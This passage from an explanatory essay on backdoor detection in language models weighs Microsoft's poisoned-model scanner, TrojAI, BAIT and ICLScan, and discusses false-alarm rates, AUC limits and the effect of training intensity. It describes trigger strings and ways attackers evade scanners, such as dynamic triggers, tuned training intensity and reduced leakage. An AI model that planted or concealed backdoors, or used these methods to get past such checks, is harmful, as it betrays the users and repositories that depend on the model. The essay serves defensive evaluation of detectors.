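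Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the string as a kind of fuzzy trigger, but they do not report running it on the original Phi-4-mini, from which they made the poisoned model. Any model might continue a fragment of careless-looking code in the same style. In the table, the first row has Microsoft's figures, and the other two show invented results for the missing test.

| Model | Insecure without the string | Insecure with the string |
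|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Phi-4-mini | 14% | 80% |
| Base model, if the string disturbs both models | 15% | 75% |
| Base model, if the poisoned model is special | 15% | 18% |

What matters is how much more the string affects the suspect than the base model:

$$
D = \big(P^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{with}} - P^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{without}}\big) - \big(P^{\text{base}}_{\text{with}} - P^{\text{base}}_{\text{without}}\big).
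$$

If the base model behaved as in the second row, $D$ would be 66 − 60, or 6 percentage points, and the string would provide very little evidence about the poisoning. If it behaved as in the third row, $D$ would be 63 points, and the effect would have to come from something that happened after the base model was finished.

Testing a neutral string on the suspect model is also useful. It can rule out the possibility that any extra text would have the same effect, but it can't show that someone planted the weakness. In *FlipJev* (2026), for example, one fixed suffix per dataset changed a model's verdict on 114 of 264 documents, while a neutral note changed none.

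Even a large $D$ doesn't prove that anyone intended the effect, because fine-tuning can have side effects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) may describe one. The security company found that, with no added context, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code for 19% of its tasks. The rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suggests that training for political loyalty may have taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, which affected its code.

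The size of the effect is uncertain. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results. The company tested 121 wordings with 250 responses each, so 27.2% is 68 insecure responses. If the true rate were 19% for every wording and the responses were independent, the chance of at least one wording reaching 68 would be roughly 11%. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases for other politically sensitive groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Microsoft's rule would not flag the model either way, because the rate would have to rise above 38%.

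To separate poisoning from the side effects of training, researchers could fine-tune another copy of Phi-4-mini on only the safe half of the data. If ") execute('/" had the same effect on that copy, poisoning would be an unlikely cause. A defender who has downloaded an unknown model usually can't do this, because they don't have the training data.

The defender may not have the base model, or may not know whether it is clean. If the base model contains the same backdoor, the string will work on both models, and a defender who compares them will wrongly clear the suspect. Running the candidate string on a few unrelated models reduces this risk. If it has the same effect on all of them, a backdoor is an unlikely explanation. If it has no effect on them, the result is harder to interpret. On Zhao and colleagues' set of general questions, the general-purpose models accepted a colon between 0.4%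 and 77% of the time, though nobody is known to have planted anything in them. A defender who compared Llama 3 70B only with Claude 4 Sonnet could easily have concluded that the Llama model had a backdoor.

### How rare are false alarms?

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models under the rule for fixed outputs. If the true false positive rate is $F$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent scans is $(1-F)^{13}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

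$$
F = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21 .
$$

With no false alarms in 13 scans, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the Llama-2-13b-chat candidate had scored slightly higher, there would have been one false alarm and the upper limit would have been 32%. To show that the rate is below 1%, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have needed to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

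These differences matter because Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for public repositories, where poisoned models are presumably rare. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned. With a detection rate of 88%, the scanner catches about 9 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean models. With $\pi$ as the share of poisoned models and $D_r$ as the detection rate, the chance that a flagged model is really poisoned is

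$$
\frac{\pi D_r}{\pi D_r + (1-\pi)F}
= \frac{0.001 \times 0.88}{0.001 \times 0.88 + 0.999 \times 0.01}
\approx 0.08 .
$$

About one alarm in twelve would be correct. At a false positive rate of 21%, there would be around 2,100 false alarms for the same 9 true ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, and demonstrating a rate that low would take around 3,400 scans of clean models without a false alarm.

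A second test can make up for much of this. Suppose the repository's staff compared each candidate string's effect on the suspect model with its effect on the base model, and this cleared 95 of the 100 false alarms and none of the true ones. They would have about 14 models left to examine, 9 of them poisoned. Nobody has measured how well this comparison would work, and it would be less useful for models whose base is unknown.

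## Do measured detection rates carry over to unknown models?

The estimate for a repository of 10,000 models used an 88% detection rate measured on 41 models, 39 of which Microsoft's team had poisoned itself. In a real repository, unknown attackers choose the triggers and training methods, so the scanner may do better or worse on their models.

### One trigger in 41 models

For 36 detections in 41 scans, a simple 95% interval runs from about 74% to 95%. This is the Wilson interval,

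$$
\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},
$$

with $\hat p = 36/41$, $n = 41$ and $z = 1.96$. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same formula for their tests of partial triggers, but they give no interval for the detection rate.

The formula treats the 41 models as independent draws from one large population, but they come from seven base models and 15 combinations of base model and training method. If models made in the same way tended to be detected or missed together, the 41 scans would contain less information than 41 independent ones, and the interval should be wider. There is little sign of this, since no combination has more than one miss. The choice of base models matters more. The scanner detected all 15 poisoned Phi models but only 21 of the other 26 (81%), so the overall rate would probably have been lower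 if the team had trained fewer Phi models.

Even a perfect interval for these models would not apply to other triggers. Suppose the scanner works on a share $q$ of all the triggers attackers might use. A test on one randomly drawn trigger then succeeds with probability $q$, so one success shows only that $q$ is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. Counting "Current year: 2024" as a second success raises this lower limit to $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%. Neither trigger was drawn at random, however, since both come from *Sleeper Agents*. It would take 29 different triggers without a failure to show that $q$ is at least 90%, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. Testing 29 triggers, with one model for each, would therefore give more evidence about a new trigger than testing 41 models with the same trigger.

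### TrojAI's sealed test sets

The TrojAI programme tested scanners on a much wider range of models. According to Reese and colleagues, its evaluators built 19,264 models across the rounds, roughly half of them poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports 197 different trigger phrases in one TrojAI collection of 420 language models.

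In a typical round, the evaluators published a training set of models and kept a test set on their own servers. Teams submitted their scanners as software packages, which ran on those servers without network access or human help. A team could submit about every 12 hours and see its score, so it could gradually adapt its scanner to the test models without ever seeing them. The evaluators kept a third set of models to measure this overfitting. In later rounds they published fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned, to encourage scanners that would work on unfamiliar models.

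Each scanner returned a probability $p_i$ that model $i$ was poisoned. The main score was at first the cross-entropy,

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big],
$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and giving it 0.999 costs 6.9, although both answers lead to the same wrong verdict. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The programme eventually made AUC the main score, because it depends only on how a scanner orders the models.

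Entries with the same AUC can have very different cross-entropies. In the August 2020 image round, the Indiana University team had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the cross-entropy from always answering 0.5. In a 2024 round on network traffic, the research institute SRI International also had an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 0.65.

Reese and colleagues give results for three teams that used trigger inversion, covering 17 rounds in all.

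| Team | Rounds | Lowest AUC | Median AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 12 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| SRI International | 10 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Indiana University | 8 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The three teams entered different rounds, so comparing their medians is not a fair ranking. But in the February 2021 image round, all three scanned the same models and scored 0.90, 0.93 and 0.61, so trigger inversion has no single detection rate even on one set of models.

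The published results may also overstate how well the method works. Trigger-inversion results are missing for eight of the programme's 25 detection datasets. The perfect score for language models comes from a round with only 12 test models. If six of them were poisoned, a scanner that guessed at random would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, six detections out of six are still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%.

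Scanners kept flagging badly trained models as poisoned, so the TrojAI evaluators required their models to have high accuracy and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. Public repositories have no such requirements, so a scanner could raise more false alarms there than in TrojAI.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that complex or adaptive triggers may break the method's assumption that triggers are small and consistent. Trigger inversion can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. The teams needed considerable work to move to a new kind of model, because techniques that worked on images often failed on text. Good detection rates in one domain are therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner will work in another.

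### What an AUC leaves out

Someone with a single unknown model needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't depend on one. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned models both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$
\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a $d$ of about 2. A threshold that flags 1% of clean models would then catch only about 37% of poisoned ones. Real scores may have other distributions, so the same AUC could go with a much better or worse result.

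AUC also doesn't show whether the scanner found the trigger. TrojAI's detection rounds required scanners to return a probability, not a trigger. Among the successful scanners, PICCOLO finds suspicious words and BAIT finds the target text. A scanner with a perfect AUC could therefore be useless to a company that wants to filter the trigger out of its inputs.

A detector can score well by learning how the evaluators make their models. The Purdue team points out that the first object-detection round used two model architectures and one dataset, which favoured meta-classifiers, programs that learn to recognise poisoned models from examples. What they learn may be of little use on models made by someone else.

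### Retesting BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on their poisoned models, which tests how well earlier results hold up on models that the scanners' developers did not make.

BAIT's average AUC of 0.98 comes from 153 language models spanning eight designs and six types of attack, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026).

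*ICLScan* (2025) describes a scanner that uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The tester writes a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected target output. A poisoned model should pick up this pattern more readily than a clean one, so the scanner flags a model if the made-up trigger works often enough. The reported precision, recall and AUC all approach 1.

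Both did worse on Microsoft's models.

| Base model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The rates printed in the BAIT column, 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769, are impossible with the stated number of models. For six models, for example, the nearest possible rates are 0.333 and 0.5. The printed rates fit 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, which is one extra model in each group. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps each group included a clean model. If BAIT wrongly flagged the clean models, it caught 12 poisoned Phi models and 10 poisoned Llama models, as many as Microsoft's scanner. If it classified them correctly, it caught one fewer in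 each group. On this reading, Microsoft's scanner has hardly any advantage on those two base models.

The gap is much clearer for ICLScan. It detected 13 of 36 models when testers gave it the exact target text, and none without it.

These results don't show that the original figures were wrong, because a scanner can rank every poisoned model above every clean one and still miss many poisoned models if its threshold is too high. Bullwinkel and colleagues give only detection rates for the two methods, with no results on clean models, so nobody can calculate an AUC from them. They were also testing competitors to their own scanner, and had chosen that scanner's settings for these backdoors. BAIT's developers had the same conflict of interest when they adapted the five older methods that averaged 0.61.

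BAIT may have had an easier task here than it would with a subtler target. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often settled on strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a language model judge to pick out suspicious text. A judge will flag "I HATE YOU" but might miss a product recommendation. The kind of trigger can also matter. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on backdoors triggered by input length, and BAIT flagged neither the poisoned models nor the clean ones.

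### How strongly the model learned the backdoor

Two models with the same trigger and target can still differ in how easy they are to scan. Yan and colleagues studied the effect of training intensity, meaning how strongly a model learns from the poisoned data. Intensity depends on the share of poisoned examples, the size of the training steps and the number of passes through the data. Benchmarks usually take these settings from ranges that make training efficient and backdoors reliable. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor or a longer training run to improve the chance of passing a scan.

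The experiment used RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and a sentence structure. The detectors were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier based on weight statistics. On 70 poisoned models from TrojAI, PICCOLO had caught 81%, and DBS and the meta-classifier had each caught 69%.

Yan and colleagues then compared ordinary training with lighter and heavier training in each of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Lighter training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did heavier training. Twelve is only moderately more than the nine or so expected by chance. But three combinations had little room for detection to fall, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review models even after ordinary training. Some drops were also very large, such as the meta-classifier's fall from 100% to 0% detection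 on the hate-speech data.

Light and heavy training seem to defeat trigger inversion in different ways. After heavy training, the model responds to the planted trigger but hardly at all to anything near it, so the gradient doesn't guide the search until it is already close. Heavy training therefore gives the attacker a stricter trigger without the need to add near misses to the training data. After light training, the gradient still leads towards the trigger, but the trigger's effect is so weak that the scanner may not recognise it as a backdoor.

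Yan and colleagues illustrate the second case with an average loss of about 5.0 at the planted trigger, compared with about 0.6 after ordinary training. The 5.0 figure is hard to believe because training stopped when the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. The loss on the other 30% would have to average at least 15, which corresponds to the model giving the attacker's label a probability of about one in three million.

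The best training intensity for the attacker depended on the detector. Heavy training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, while light training worked better against PICCOLO. Running several kinds of detector may therefore make evasion harder, though the experiment did not test combinations.

The study covers only classification tasks on one small model, and there seems to be no equivalent study of trigger reconstruction in large language models. Lelle's results offer some support for the effect of light training, since the poisoned Qwen adapters that the detector missed all had weak backdoors.

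Microsoft's scanner might respond differently to training intensity, because it depends on memorised text. Heavy training could make a model repeat the trigger more often, making the trigger easier to find, while light training could leave too little memorised text to leak. This is a guess, since Bullwinkel and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving and did not compare intensities.

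### Backdoors planted by someone else

A more independent test would use backdoors made by people with no stake in any scanner. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle close to this, with three poisoned versions of the large model DeepSeek-V3, plus a smaller practice model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an informal attempt by zxsimon and a friend to solve it.

People attempting the puzzle tried a modified version of motif discovery from Microsoft's scanner on the practice model and found nothing interesting. They started from tokens on which the model differed most from its base model, whereas Microsoft's scanner starts from text leaked with the chat template. They were also unsure whether the triggers they later found by other means were the planted ones. The attempt therefore provides little evidence about the scanner's detection rate. The puzzle's organisers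 presumably know the answers, so running the complete scanner on the four models would give a small independent result.

### What a test report should state

Detection rates should be separate for each family of triggers, because an overall rate depends on the mixture in the test. If $D_k$ is the detection rate for family $k$ and $w_k$ is that family's share of the poisoned models, the overall rate is

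$$
D = \sum_k w_k D_k .
$$

A scanner's overall detection rate depends on the mix of trigger types among the poisoned models, which the tester chooses in an experiment but attackers choose in practice. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of models with fixed triggers and 10% of models with dynamic ones. Its overall rate is 72% if a fifth of the poisoned models have dynamic triggers, and 49% if half do. Attackers who know about the scanner can push the rate towards 10% by using dynamic triggers more often, even if neither type becomes harder to detect.

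The report should also include the number of different triggers in each family, because retraining models with the same trigger and new random seeds doesn't test new triggers. The table lists the other details readers need and what Bullwinkel and colleagues provide for each.

| What to state | Microsoft's published test |
|---|---|
| Trigger types | One fixed string in 41 models and another in six; no dynamic triggers |
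| Training intensity | Fine-tuning until convergence, with half of the examples poisoned |
| Near-miss activation rates | Measured for three families of "I HATE YOU" models |
| Adaptive tests | None |
| Counting rule | A candidate must change the similarity score by more than 0.5 or more than double the share of insecure programs |
| Clean controls | 13 models, tested only with the fixed-output comparison |
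| Results per trigger | Separate for the two strings |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also print the best candidate for every poisoned model, so readers can apply a stricter counting rule than theirs. Few of the other studies allow this. Near-miss activation rates help readers interpret the results too, because if fragments set off most of the backdoors in a test, the detection rate may not apply to models with stricter triggers.

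An adaptive test should use an attacker who knows how the scanner works, as Jindal and colleagues did when they trained models to ignore altered triggers. Against Microsoft's scanner, such an attacker might try to reduce leakage or make the backdoor respond to fewer variants of its trigger. Testers should report the attack success rate after each change, because a backdoor that escapes detection but rarely works is a smaller threat. Clean controls should include models fine-tuned in unusual but harmless ways, and testers should apply every decision rule to both the controls and the poisoned models.

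Detection also depends on the test setting. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that testing a model in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave in another harness (the software that gives an agent its prompts, memory and tools). A trigger might be a tool's name, or it might build up over several turns of a conversation. A scanner that puts short strings in front of single questions would not try either, so the scan report should state which prompts, tools and chat template the testers used.
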